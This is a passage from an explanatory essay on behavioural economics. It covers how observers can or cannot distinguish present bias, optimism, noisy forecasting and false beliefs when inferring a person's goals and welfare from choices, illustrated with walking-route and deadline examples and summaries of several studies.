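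Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make a person's goal easier to infer if the observer models the bias correctly. In the random problems, every kind of bias except loss aversion, when set to at least one of its strengths, made the person's behaviour reveal more about the goal than rational behaviour did.

Their driving simulation shows how this happens. A driver had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much she cared about speed, and the observer knew how many steps ahead she planned. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whatever her preferences were. The observer therefore gave her true preferences an average probability of 25 percent, which is no better than a guess. When she planned only three steps ahead and cared enough about speed, she left the road to overtake, and the average rose to 50 percent. (These are geometric averages,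 calculated from the scores that Chan and colleagues report.)

Beth's detour is informative for the same reason. With the earlier utilities, a walker who didn't discount would take the short route to the café whenever its delayed utility was above 10, so an observer would learn only that it was above 10. Beth's detour narrows this utility to the range worked out earlier, but only for an observer who knows why she took it and how steeply she discounts. Chan and colleagues note that using a bias this way requires a precise model of it.

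### The planner and the person at the door

Several rows of the table list the café as the place Alice should go because it has the higher undiscounted utility, but she would prefer D2 when standing at its door.

One argument for the long-run view is that Alice's preference for the café is more stable. She holds it when she plans ahead and loses it only when a donut is close. People also spend money to help them keep to their plans. Peysakhovich mentions people who pay a personal trainer to force them out of bed at six in the morning, which would be pointless if they could rely on themselves to get up.

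But the person who hires the trainer is still planning ahead. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, warn that a bias that affects a choice may also affect the decision whether to face that choice. If planners are too strict with themselves, they will also be too willing to pay for strictness. We can therefore infer from the trainer's fee what the planner wants, but not that the planner is right.

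Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of Norma, who prefers salad for lunch until lunchtime, when she prefers pizza. The standard model describes her with a β below 1, and many economists call this a bias. But one could also say that people are happiest living in the moment and over-intellectualise when they plan. The same β fits her choices on either interpretation, so it seems we can't tell from the model which preference is the mistake. The second interpretation is harder to believe about Fred, who regrets every cigarette, although its defenders could answer that he feels the regret when he isn't craving one.

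Undiscounted utility has a further problem under hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the café's delayed utility were 12 instead of 20. The café would still be worth 2 without discounting, compared with 0 for a donut. But with k = 1, Alice would prefer the donut at D2's door *and* when she set out. Only a much earlier plan, such as one made 30 steps before she left, would favour the café. An observer who called the café her goal would be siding with a distant planner against the Alice who actually chose the route. (Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1 avoids this, because she would agree with the distant planner until a reward was immediate.)

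One reply in welfare economics is to stop looking for a single true preference. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed an approach that, according to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, defines welfare directly by people's choices and makes no claim about hidden objectives. In Bernheim and Taubinsky's account, an analyst may set a choice aside only if the person misunderstood her options or their results, given the information she had, and would also choose differently in some other setting.

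If Alice overlooked a sign for D1, her walk to D2 was a mistake by this test. If she gave in to temptation, it may not have been, since at D2's door she knew what a donut was and where the café was. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that when we call this weakness of will, we may just be disagreeing with her about what to want. The choice of explanation therefore also affects what a friend does by intervening. Telling Alice about D1 helps her do what she already wants, while keeping her away from D2 favors one of her preferences over another.

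If an analyst accepts both of Norma's preferences, he can't say whether salad or pizza is better for her. He may still be able to say that she is better off with salad and 50 cents than with pizza, and worse off with salad than with pizza and 75 cents. Alice's two preferences also conflict only in some cases. With k = 1, they conflict over D2 and the café if the café's delayed utility is between about 15 and 33. Below that range she prefers the donut both at the start and at the door, and above it she prefers the café both times.

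Evidence about the brain might justify setting aside some choices made under temptation. Bernheim and Rangel used research on the mesolimbic dopamine system, which helps people learn about rewards, to argue that analysts should not defer to choices that addicts make in the presence of cues such as the sight of a drug. The argument could apply to Fred, but extending it to Alice would require evidence that a donut shop affects her in a similar way. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) uses separate functions for how a person decides and for her welfare. A cue may temporarily weaken the influence of her long-run utility on her choice, but calling that choice a mistake requires a separate judgment about what is good for her.

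Other economists treat the person at each moment as a separate self and count a change as an improvement only if it harms none of these selves. Under that rule, neither the café nor the donut is an improvement on the other, because each is worse for one of Alice's selves. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes this rule and long-run utility as the two common standards, and proves that long-run utility violates the paper's version of the no-harm condition. It proposes an alternative called menu-contingent utilitarianism, but an analyst can apply it only by making assumptions about how each self values the past.

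Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer avoid the conflict by assuming that people care about the options available to them as well as the one they choose. Beth's goal might then be to eat at the café without having to resist a donut on the way. Her detour would make sense even if she were certain she could resist, and there would be no bias to correct. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out, however, that if Beth cares about what she herself turns down, her own choices may not show what a friend should choose for her, because she turns nothing down when the friend decides.

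*Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* (Feigenbaum, 2015) shows that, in a model of lifetime saving with a constant interest rate, a time-inconsistent person's spending is also optimal for someone with suitable time-consistent preferences. Feigenbaum proposes to measure the first person's welfare by the second person's utility. By that measure, a government programme that holds people to their early plans can only make them worse off. But he chose the second person's preferences to make the actual spending optimal, so his measure could never show that someone with the same resources should have spent them differently.

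A friend can give a naive Alice some help without deciding which of her preferences counts. When Alice sets out on the short route, she wrongly expects to walk past D2 without stopping. Under Bernheim and Taubinsky's test, her choice of route would be a mistake if she could have learned from her own past behaviour that she would stop, even if eating the donut was not a mistake. Her friend can tell her what usually happens at D2 and let her decide. If Alice believes her friend, she will choose as Beth does, even if that means going straight to D1.

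## When do different explanations predict the same choices?

A friend who doesn't know why Alice stopped at D2 can often find out by watching her for longer. But some explanations are *observationally equivalent*, which means that every possible observation of some kind is as probable under one as under another. More observations of that kind can't help him choose between those explanations.

Whether two explanations are equivalent always depends on the kind of observation used to compare them. Two explanations can predict the same steps for Alice but different answers if someone asks her where she is going.

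### Optimism and present bias

Suppose someone has ten hours of work to do over two days, and working w hours in a day causes her w²/2 units of fatigue. Long days are disproportionately tiring, so her total fatigue is lowest if she works five hours each day.

If she has a present bias of β = 0.8, with δ = 1, she will plan exactly that split a week ahead. Both days are still in the future, so she multiplies both costs by 0.8 and the comparison between them doesn't change. On the first morning, however, she discounts only the second day. She chooses the w that minimises

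w²/2 + 0.8 × (10 − w)²/2

The minimum is where w = 0.8 × (10 − w), which gives w = 4.44. She leaves 5.56 hours for the second day.

Someone with no present bias can make the same choices if she is too optimistic. Suppose she believes that work on any later day will be only 0.8 times as tiring as it really will be, perhaps because she always expects to be better rested. A week ahead, she also plans five hours each day, since her optimism applies equally to both days. On the first morning she can feel how tiring today's work is, so she underestimates only tomorrow's. She therefore minimises the same expression and also does 4.44 hours that day.

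The present-biased person and the optimist also make the same choices on longer jobs, if the present-biased person is naive and the optimist never learns from experience. On a fifteen-hour job spread over three days, both work 4.29, 4.76 and 5.95 hours. An observer with all their plans and timesheets still couldn't tell which was which. A sophisticated person with the same β would work 4.32 hours on the first day, only about two minutes more, so timesheets are also poor evidence of whether a present-biased person is naive.

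People can be optimistic about the amount of work as well as how unpleasant it will be. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker propose in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* that people underestimate how big a job is because expecting an easy job is pleasant. As a result, they spread their work badly. By their formulas, someone who thinks the ten-hour job will take 8.89 hours does half of that, 4.44 hours, on the first day and then finds 5.56 hours left. The two explanations predict the same hours worked but different plans. If she had already believed a week earlier that the job would take 8.89 hours, she would have planned 4.44 hours for each day.

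Changing optimism can also make a person wish to bind herself, though economists often treat that wish as a sign of time-inconsistent preferences. Suppose that the night before a job, she thinks it will take ten hours but foresees that by morning she will think it takes 8.89. If she can set herself a minimum for the first day, the formulas give five hours if we ignore the pleasure of anticipation to simplify the arithmetic. A sophisticated person with β = 0.8 would set the same minimum. It is odd to foresee becoming more optimistic without learning anything new, but it is about as odd to foresee wanting something one now thinks unwise.

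An observer who assumes rational expectations, as economists often do, must attribute the 4.44 hours to present bias. Brunnermeier and colleagues prefer to look at evidence about beliefs as well. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1979 that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even when they have often missed their schedules before.

A present-biased person might want a binding minimum for the first day, while an optimist may only need a record of how tired she was last time. The timesheet alone could also come from someone who made no mistake. If tomorrow's work really will be 0.8 times as tiring, say because the office will be quiet, then 4.44 hours is the right amount to do today.

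### Noisy foresight and hyperbolic discounting

Softmax noise could not explain why Fred smokes every day, because it doesn't push his choices in a consistent direction. Noise in a person's *forecasts* can push her choices in a consistent direction if she sensibly allows for it. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that someone who gives the future its full weight, but forecasts it imprecisely, can behave just like a hyperbolic discounter.

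Let u be the true utility of an outcome at delay t. The person doesn't know u, so she combines two sources of information:

1. Her prior is what she expects of outcomes of this sort before thinking about this one. It is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
2. Her forecast, s, comes from imagining the outcome. It is right on average, but its error has a variance of νt, which grows with the delay because distant events are harder to imagine.

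Bayes' rule tells her to weight each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The weight on the forecast is therefore

(1/νt) / (1/νt + 1/σ²) = 1 / (1 + at), where a = ν/σ²

Her best estimate of u is μ + (s − μ)/(1 + at). If μ is zero, this averages out over many forecasts at

u / (1 + at)

This is the hyperbolic curve, with a in place of k. The person is right to rely less on a less reliable forecast, but an observer who knows u will see her giving distant outcomes too little weight.

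Alice's walk fits this explanation. Suppose a = 1 and she forecasts each good or bad part of a meal separately, with a prior mean of zero. Her average estimates from the starting point then equal the values in the earlier table of restaurants, so she tends to set out for the café. At D2's door she knows how good the donut will taste, but her forecast of the café meal, still two steps away, is imprecise, so she tends to go in. Her route varies from day to day because her forecasts do, but she doesn't discount the future.

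Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Swerving would lower her utility by 2, and hitting the pothole would lower it by 4. She knows that hitting a pothole lowers it by 1 on average, and she sees this one so poorly that she gives her forecast a weight of only a tenth. On average she therefore estimates the loss at 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, which is less than 2, so she drives on. It would be implausible to explain her choice by saying that she doesn't care what happens to her in the next few seconds.

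Blanchard and Hayden studied monkeys choosing between sooner and later rewards on a screen. In an abstract version of the task, the monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 percent per second. When the same timing appeared in a foraging task, they showed very little discounting. This difference makes sense if the monkeys understood the foraging task better, but it would be surprising if discounting were a fixed taste.

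The person's apparent discounting is exactly hyperbolic only if the variance of their forecasts grows in proportion to the delay. If the variance grows more slowly, the apparent discount rate still falls with delay. The person would look like an exponential discounter only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

The prior mean matters more. If μ = 1 and a = 0.1, an outcome worth 0.5 appears on average to be worth 0.75 when it is ten periods away, so delay makes it more attractive, which would not happen with an ordinary discounter. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the mean is often near zero, because good and bad events are both common and even a pleasant event takes time that a person could have spent on something else.

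An observer might not be able to detect the difference from people's choices. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows how often people choose an earlier reward over a later one, for various reward sizes and delays, and who also sees some choices between lotteries that pay out immediately. He fits a model in which people truly discount and make normally distributed errors. Gabaix and Laibson prove that he will estimate the curve 1/(1 + at) exactly and that his model will predict every choice probability correctly.

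The proof covers choices between rewards, but not choices about whether to limit one's later options. The patient forecaster expects to judge rewards more accurately later, so she has no reason to restrict what she can do then. She behaves like a naive discounter, never like a sophisticated one, and would not take Beth's detour around D2.

The explanation also seems less natural for a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, since nobody has to imagine how much $110 is. Someone could still be unsure how much she will enjoy spending it, but this uncertainty seems unlikely to grow much overnight.

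### Discount rates that vary

A person might also discount exponentially, but more steeply on some days than on others. *Variable time preference*, by He, Golman and Bhatia, shows that this can make her look like a hyperbolic discounter if her choices are also a little noisy.

They consider a choice between $5 now and $10 in a month, and the same choice with both payments a month later. An exponential discounter with a fixed δ ranks the two payments the same way both times. But suppose that δ is 0.7 per month when she is in a patient mood and 0.25 when she is in an impatient one, that each mood is equally likely, and that she follows the softmax rule with alpha at 1. (These two moods are a simplification, since He and colleagues let δ vary over a continuous range.) Her chances of taking the $5 are:

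| Choice | Patient mood | Impatient mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 now or $10 in a month | 12% | 92% | 52% |
| $5 in a month or $10 in two months | 20% | 65% | 42% |

She usually takes the smaller payment when it is immediate and usually waits when both payments are further off, the pattern that hyperbolic discounting explains. Delaying both payments by a month multiplies the difference between their values by δ. When she is in an impatient mood, the difference shrinks from 2.5 to about 0.6, and she chooses almost at random. When she is in a patient mood, the difference shrinks only from 2 to 1.4. Her patient moods therefore have more influence on choices about the distant future.

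This result requires both her changing moods and her errors. If her moods varied but she made no errors, she would take the $5 half the time in both choices. If she made errors but δ stayed at its average of 0.475, she would usually take the $5 in both.

He and colleagues searched a wide range of payments, delays and model settings. The usual choice changed in the hyperbolic direction in 0.73 percent of their tests and never in the opposite direction. In the rest, it stayed the same, often because one payment was much better than the other. So the two models can produce the same kind of reversal, but they don't match on every choice, unlike the patient forecaster and the confused scientist's discounter.

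The match is closer for averages. If δ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average weight on an outcome at delay t is

∫ δ^t dδ = 1 / (1 + t)

which is the hyperbola with k = 1. The same arithmetic applies to a crowd of people who each have their own fixed δ. An observer who averages over them could find a hyperbolic curve even though none of them ever reverses a preference.

He and colleagues also fitted their model to choices by 81 students in two experiments. Each student made 240 choices about money, seeing every pair of options four times. The repetitions show how often a student chooses differently when the options are the same. He and colleagues report that varying exponential discounting explained individual students' choice probabilities better than the hyperbolic models they compared it with. However, the payments were hypothetical, so no student had to resist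 a real temptation.

The models also disagree when one option is better in every respect. Mood makes no difference to a choice between $10 now and $7.50 now, so a person whose inconsistency comes mainly from her moods will rarely choose the $7.50. A model with a fixed δ of 0.5 and only softmax noise predicts as many errors in this choice as in one between $10 now and $15 in a month, because the options differ in discounted value by $2.50 in both cases.

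### Starting to wait and then giving up

On a day when the Noodle Shop is open, Beth orders noodles, waits ten minutes, and leaves to buy a sandwich next door. She may have run out of patience, but McGuire and Kable (2012) point out in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* that giving up like this can also be the best choice for someone who doesn't know how long the wait will be.

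For example, suppose Beth values the noodles at 10 and the sandwich at 4, and loses 0.2 for each minute she waits. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her noodles will come in the next ten minutes, with every moment equally likely, and a 20 percent chance that the kitchen has mislaid her order and will take an hour.

When she orders, she expects to wait 16 minutes on average. After five minutes without noodles, it has become more likely that the kitchen mislaid the order, and she expects to wait another 20 minutes. After ten minutes, she is sure that it did, and she has 50 minutes to go. *The longer she has waited, the longer she expects the rest of the wait to be.*

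From the beginning, her best plan is to wait ten minutes and then leave. That plan is worth 7.6 to her, compared with 4 for buying the sandwich at once. After ten minutes, staying is worth 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 0, and the sandwich is still worth 4. She still wants the noodles as much as before, but she leaves because her belief has changed.

Whether it makes sense for her to give up after waiting a while depends on the kind of delay she expects. If she were certain that the noodles would arrive within ten minutes, the expected remaining wait would shrink as time passed, and she would have no reason to leave. If the noodles were equally likely to arrive in every minute, however long she had already waited, the expected remaining wait would stay the same. Giving up makes sense when the expected remaining wait grows as she waits, as it often does with a late bus or an unanswered call.

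Hyperbolic discounting alone does not easily explain this behaviour. If Beth knew that the noodles would take twenty minutes, their discounted value would rise as she waited, while the sandwich's value stayed at 4. If she preferred to wait at the start, she would prefer it even more strongly later. An observer who wants to blame temptation therefore has to suppose that something else changed, such as her hunger, which is possible but would need evidence.

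McGuire and Kable found in experiments that people adjusted how long they waited based on the delays they had experienced. Someone who has often waited in vain may therefore give up sooner than someone equally patient who has been luckier. False beliefs and planning biases can predict the same waiting time before a person quits if the observer doesn't know what delays she expected.

A person may also doubt that the reward will come at all. In an experiment described in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children could get a second marshmallow if they waited up to 15 minutes without eating the first. They waited an average of 734 seconds in the baseline condition. Children who had experienced broken commitments waited 535 seconds if the outcome had been bad and 394 if it had been good. Someone who saw only the waiting times could easily conclude that these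 children had less self-control. The results fit a difference in trust, although a broken promise might also put a child in a bad mood, which could shorten her wait without changing what she believed.

### Finishing before a deadline

People may pay a fine or file their taxes at the last minute because they procrastinate, or because some days suit the task better than others and they kept hoping for a better one. Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack prove in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* that completion times alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

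Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The person can do the task once, on any day up to a deadline, and may face a penalty if she misses it.
- Each day she learns what doing the task today would cost her or give her. These payoffs are independent draws from a single distribution, which never changes. She knows the distribution but not the later draws.
- She discounts quasi-hyperbolically and is either fully sophisticated or fully naive.
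- The observer sees none of the payoffs. He does know the exact probability, for each day, that she will do the task if she hasn't done it yet.

Under these assumptions, the probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever her β and δ, because each passing day leaves her fewer chances of a better draw. Conversely, for any series of daily probabilities that are between 0 and 1 and never fall, and for any β and δ, some distribution of payoffs would make a person with that β and δ produce exactly that series. (For a naive person, the proof also requires δ to be below 1 and missing the deadline to carry a real penalty.) A fall in the probability would therefore rule out the whole model, but the observer can never use such a series to estimate β.

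A task with two days shows how this works. It has to be done by tomorrow, and δ = 1.

One person is time-consistent, and the task takes her either 1 or 3 units of effort each day, with equal probability. She expects it to take 2 units on average tomorrow, so she does it today if it takes 1, which happens half the time.

Another person is present-biased, with β = 0.5. The task costs her 0 on half of days, 2 on a quarter and 8 on a quarter. She expects a cost of 2.5 tomorrow but counts it as 1.25, so she does the task today only if it costs 0, which also happens half the time. When it costs 2, she puts it off, although doing it today would save her 0.5 on average. The observer can't detect this mistake because he sees only the dates.

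Heidhues and Strack give a more realistic example, in which two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is time-consistent, and the other is present-biased (β = 0.8) and sophisticated. Paying is inconvenient, and the inconvenience varies more from day to day for the second person. On every one of the 30 days, their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. Each has about a 73 percent chance of paying on the last day if she hasn't paid before then, so a rush at the deadline is not a sign of present bias.

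In practice, researchers get an estimate of β by assuming that the payoffs follow some familiar distribution. To see how much this matters, Heidhues and Strack took a time-consistent person with five days to finish a task and payoffs from a uniform distribution. They let the observer know the exact daily probabilities, the true δ of 1, and the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs. He had to guess only the shape of the distribution. The true β was 1, but these were his best estimates:

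| Shape he assumes | β if he assumes she is naive | β if he assumes she is sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

If he tried only the four wrong shapes and kept the best fit, he would conclude that she was naive with a β of about 0.82. The fit would be so close that, in a real data set, he would have no sign of his mistake. A longer record might not help either. In a variant where the person was naive with a β of 0.9, his estimates became less accurate as the number of days grew.

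He couldn't learn much from offering her an earlier deadline either. Under these assumptions, even a sophisticated, present-biased person never wants one, because each extra day gives her another chance of a low cost. She may therefore be present-biased even if she turns the offer down.

The assumption that the distribution never changes helps the observer, though it may seem to favour the person's privacy. Without it, a task might be no burden on the days when she does it and a heavy one on the days when she doesn't. Any record would then fit any kind of discounting, and we could no longer even predict that the probability never falls.

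Heidhues and Strack caution that, despite their result, present bias may still be a major reason why people finish tasks late, and that other kinds of data can reveal it. If the observer also knew how much a sophisticated person would pay each day to keep the option of doing the task later, he could rule out some values of β and δ. Even then, with five days of data from the time-consistent person above, and δ correctly set at 1, any β from 0.82 to 1.28 would fit. With twenty days, he could estimate β closely.

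### When the observer knows how she discounts

An observer who knew a person's β or k exactly might still be unable to infer her goal. For example, suppose a person at a shop counter discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and follows the softmax rule with alpha = 1. She can choose a donut or fruit. The fruit gives her a utility of 3 immediately and nothing later.

The donut may be like Alice's, which gives 10 immediately and −10 in regret one step later, and so is worth 5 at the counter. Or it may give her 5 immediately and no regret, which also makes it worth 5. She chooses the donut 88 percent of the time in both cases, so the observer can't tell them apart, however many of her choices at that counter they see. But the donut's undiscounted utility is 0 if she regrets it, so her goal is the fruit, and 5 if she doesn't, so her goal is the donut.

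Skalse and Abate (AAAI 2025) studied this problem for non-exponential discounters in general. They assumed that the observer knows a person's whole policy, meaning how she chooses in every situation she might face. They found that this policy generally does not determine her rewards well enough to identify the policy that would be best for her, even if the observer has the right model of how she discounts and plans.

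The counter example is easier to resolve than the general case, because choices made in advance would distinguish the two explanations. If she had to order one step ahead, she would choose the donut about 54 percent of the time if she was going to regret it and 73 percent of the time if she wasn't. Two steps ahead, she would usually order the fruit if she expected to regret the donut, and would still usually order the donut if she didn't.

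## Which observations tell the explanations apart?

Ordering a step or two ahead distinguished two people who had behaved identically at the shop counter. An observer of Alice and Beth can also get new evidence by telling them something, watching them again, changing the delays or the stakes, or offering to take an option away. Each change matters under some explanations but not others.

In this table, the false belief is about which shops are open, and "noisy planning" covers both slips and careless plans.

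| What changes | False belief | Naive discounting | Sophisticated discounting | Noisy planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns the truth about the shops | Changes her route | No change | No change | No change |
| She makes the trip again | Same detour until she learns better | Same detour | Same detour | Seldom the same detour |
| Every delay grows by the same amount | No change | Walks past D2 | Takes the short route | No change |
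| Someone offers to rule out D2 in advance | Sees no point | Sees no point | Accepts, and may pay | Little interest, but may accept by mistake |
| Every utility doubles | No change, unless she now checks the facts | No change | No change | Fewer slips |
| She gets more time to plan | No change, unless she uses it to check the facts | No change | No change | Better plans |
| Where she turns | Where she meets the fact that corrects her | Close to the temptation | Well before the temptation | Anywhere, but mostly where the options are nearly equal |

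Suppose every kitchen takes two steps longer to serve. With the earlier utilities and k = 1, the donut is worth 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 to Alice at D2's door, and the café is worth −10/5 + 20/6 = 1.33, so she walks on. Beth no longer needs a detour. One extra step would not change Alice's choice, because the donut would still be worth more than the café (1.67 against 1.50).

Higher stakes reduce slips because they widen the gap between options. With alpha at 2, doubling every utility cuts Beth's chance of taking the long route by mistake from 12 percent to below 2 percent. Doubling doesn't change a discounter's choice, because the utilities she compares all double. Raising only the café's value can change it, though, since even a naive Alice walks past the donut if she likes the café enough.

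A careless planner should get her extra time before she leaves home. Suppose instead that a friend makes Alice wait two steps at D2's door before she may go in. The wait lowers the donut's value to 0.83, while the café, which she can head for at once, is still worth 1.67. A naive discounter would therefore walk on too, and the test would no longer distinguish her from a careless planner.

Limited planning doesn't fit the second row well. Someone who never looks more than three steps ahead will make the same mistake every day, as a discounter does. In that case, giving her more time to plan is the better test, if she uses the time to look further ahead.

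### Where she turns

If the Noodle Shop's door were a few steps off the long route, Beth would walk up to it, find it closed and come back if she wanted noodles, but she would go straight past if she was avoiding D2. She chose her route at the fork, although nothing there had changed.

Alice's steps are less informative, because the road to D2 is also the road to the café. A different map would help, with D2 one step off the café road and a shortcut to it from near the start. If Alice had wanted a D2 donut all along, she would take the shortcut. If she were instead prone to temptation, she would stay on the café road and turn off late, if at all. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with δ = 1 would never turn off, because the donut would never be immediate while she was on the road. A hyperbolic discounter might, if the donut was tempting enough. The map could therefore also separate these two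 forms of discounting, which predict the same steps on the original streets.

### Beth's second day

The day after her first walk, Beth knows the Noodle Shop is closed and takes the long route again. The observer starts from the probabilities he reached after the first walk.

If she is avoiding D2, she has the same reason as before to take the long route, so the probability that she takes it is still 0.9. If she went for noodles yesterday, she has no reason to go that way today. She would be heading for the café and would take the long route only by mistake, with probability 0.119. The probability is also 0.119 if yesterday's detour was just noise.

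| Explanation | After the first walk | Probability of the long route on day two | Posterior if she takes it | Posterior if she takes the short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding temptation | 28% | 0.9 | 75% | 4% |
| Noodles and a false belief | 63% | 0.119 | 22% | 84% |
| Noise | 8% | 0.119 | 3% | 11% |

If Beth takes the long route again on a second day, the ranking of the explanations reverses. The penalty for requiring finely balanced utilities applies only once, because every utility setting that fits her first walk also predicts the second. If she takes the long route on a third day, the probability that she is avoiding temptation rises to 96 percent.

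The observer has assumed that alpha is 2. If he allowed that Beth might be more careless, a second detour would be weaker evidence against noise, but her other steps would then have to look careless too.

He has also left out two explanations that predict the long route every day. Beth may enjoy the walk, or she may go that way from habit. Watching her for a month would not distinguish either from avoiding temptation. Closing D2 for a day, and telling her before she sets out, probably would. If she was avoiding the donut, she can now take the short route safely, but someone who enjoys the walk would still go the long way.

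### Showing people their own record

Giving a person news about a shop can't test her beliefs about her own time. The optimist and the naive present-biased person in the previous section kept identical timesheets. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) tried to distinguish such people by telling them what they had done.

An optimist who sees that she put work off learns that her days are fuller than she expected, so she should divide the work differently next time. A naive present-biased person learns that she is more impatient than she thought. This doesn't change how much she does in the evening, which depends on her actual impatience, but it gives her a reason to commit herself in the morning.

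The experiment followed 209 undergraduates for two weeks. Each Monday morning, they divided ten tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening. Each task involved dragging nineteen sliders on a screen to set positions, which typically took 80 seconds. On Monday evening, just before starting, they divided the tasks again. The morning's division had a one-in-five chance of taking effect, or four in five if the student had chosen to commit to it. Committing meant doing a number of extra tasks.

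In the second week, 109 of the students, chosen at random, first read a neutral summary of whether they had moved any tasks on the first Monday evening and how their bedtimes had compared with their predictions.

Among students who saw no summary, each task put off in the first week was associated with 0.33 more tasks put off in the second. The summary lowered that figure by 0.41, to about zero, as optimism predicts. It also raised the number of tasks students would take on in exchange for commitment, by 0.44 for each task they had put off, as present bias predicts. Breig and colleagues conclude that both optimism and present bias contributed to the delays.

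After seeing the summary, students who had put work off seemed to plan less work for the second Monday, although the estimate is imprecise. An optimist who had learned how busy her Mondays were would plan less. The summary might simply have embarrassed students into working harder on Monday evening, but embarrassment would not obviously make them plan less. The students' bedtimes also suggest optimism, since on average they went to bed 38 minutes later than they had predicted, and the summary made their predictions more accurate.

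The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Only 15 percent of the students put off any work in the first week, and another 15 percent brought work forward, so the estimates depend on about 60 people. The effect on putting off work is about twice its standard error, barely enough to distinguish it from zero.

Breig and colleagues also classified students who had changed their first-week plans and then seen the summary, matching each with a similar student who had not seen it. They counted a student as having a belief problem if she cut her postponed work by more than her match did, and a discounting problem if her demand for commitment rose by more. By this method, 39 percent had only the belief problem, 25 percent only the discounting problem, 21 percent both and 15 percent neither. But if each comparison were a coin toss, about a quarter of the students would fall into each group.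 With only thirty or so students, these percentages are weak evidence of how common each problem is.

### Discounting without any delay

The standard test for present bias is to lengthen every delay by the same amount. Researchers often instead ask people how much payments at many delays are worth to them now, then fit a curve to the answers. If the curve is hyperbolic, they infer that the person discounts hyperbolically.

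Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, show that arithmetic mistakes can produce the same curve. They asked people to value payments such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4 percent of what was left. People received the money immediately, so they had nothing to be impatient about. The correct value here is $30.64, and anyone who valued the payment differently risked losing money.

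People undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. Hyperbolic discounters appear to follow the same pattern with short and long delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to these answers, they got a β of 0.85, which researchers would normally read as strong evidence of present bias.

The 500 people in this part of the study also valued payments with real delays. Those who made larger mistakes about shrinking tended to look more hyperbolic about time, with a correlation of 0.34. That is high for this field, but it means that one set of answers accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in the other. (Careless answers lower the correlation, so the true link may be stronger.)

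Enke and colleagues also asked people how likely it was that their choice was not the best one for them. Those who were confident in their choices discounted almost exponentially, so most of the hyperbolic pattern came from people who doubted theirs. In another test, 302 people saw the amounts or dates written as algebraic expressions, and their choices became more hyperbolic. A real taste for immediate rewards should not depend on how hard the amounts or dates are to work out.

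Researchers can separate present bias from misjudged waits by moving both payments later by the same amount and seeing whether the person's choice changes. The wait between the payments stays the same length, so a person who misjudges long waits misjudges it equally both times. Enke and colleagues found that complexity did not distort estimates of present bias made this way.

Their main evidence concerns money, though one version uses food-delivery vouchers. Someone who is bad at compound percentages may still be tempted at D2's door, where she has nothing to calculate. Moving both payments also doesn't rule out the earlier alternatives to present bias, such as doubt that a promised payment will arrive.

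### Changing the future but not the present

By closing D2 for a day, the observer changes what comes after Beth's next step at the fork, but not how tiring that step is on either road. Economists look for similar changes in records of ordinary choices. They have to assume that something affects an option's future value but not its immediate payoff, an assumption they call an *exclusion restriction*.

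Without such an assumption, an observer can't infer a person's discounting from their choices. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove this for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounters whose choices follow the softmax formula. For any β and δ, some set of utilities reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly, so an observer who can choose the utilities freely can't rule out any value of β.

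An exclusion restriction removes some of that freedom. If the immediate payoffs of two options stay fixed, and alpha is 1, then

change in log odds = βδ × change in the future advantage

where the log odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing one option divided by the probability of choosing the other. Suppose a bonus for choosing the first option, due in the next period, goes up by 2 units of utility. The person had been equally likely to choose either, and now she chooses the first about five times as often. Her log odds have risen by 1.6, so βδ = 0.8.

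She might be present-biased, with β = 0.8 and δ = 1, or merely impatient, with β = 1 and δ = 0.8. Either way, a bonus one period away has a weight of 0.8. A bonus two periods away would help distinguish the two, because its weight, βδ², is 0.8 if she is present-biased and 0.64 if she is merely impatient. Abbring and colleagues show that two exclusion restrictions usually leave only a limited number of possible pairs of β and δ.

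The pairs are hard to separate in practice. Abbring and colleagues found that an observer can estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ individually, because β and δ enter the equations in nearly interchangeable ways. Their method also assumes the person is sophisticated and doesn't easily extend to naive people. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people willing to restrict their own later choices.

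The dates on which people meet a single deadline can't reveal β, as the previous section explained. This is true even though deadlines might seem to offer the right kind of variation, since they increase the penalty for waiting without making the task harder. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) asked whether a series of deadlines could reveal β.

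The example resembles a parking fine that increases by 20 three times, after days 20, 40 and 60. For a time-consistent person, the inconvenience of paying is zero on 1 percent of days and otherwise equally likely to be any amount up to about 1,485. Her daily chance of paying rises before each deadline and drops just after it. The earlier proof applies only when the daily chance of paying never falls, so it doesn't settle this case.

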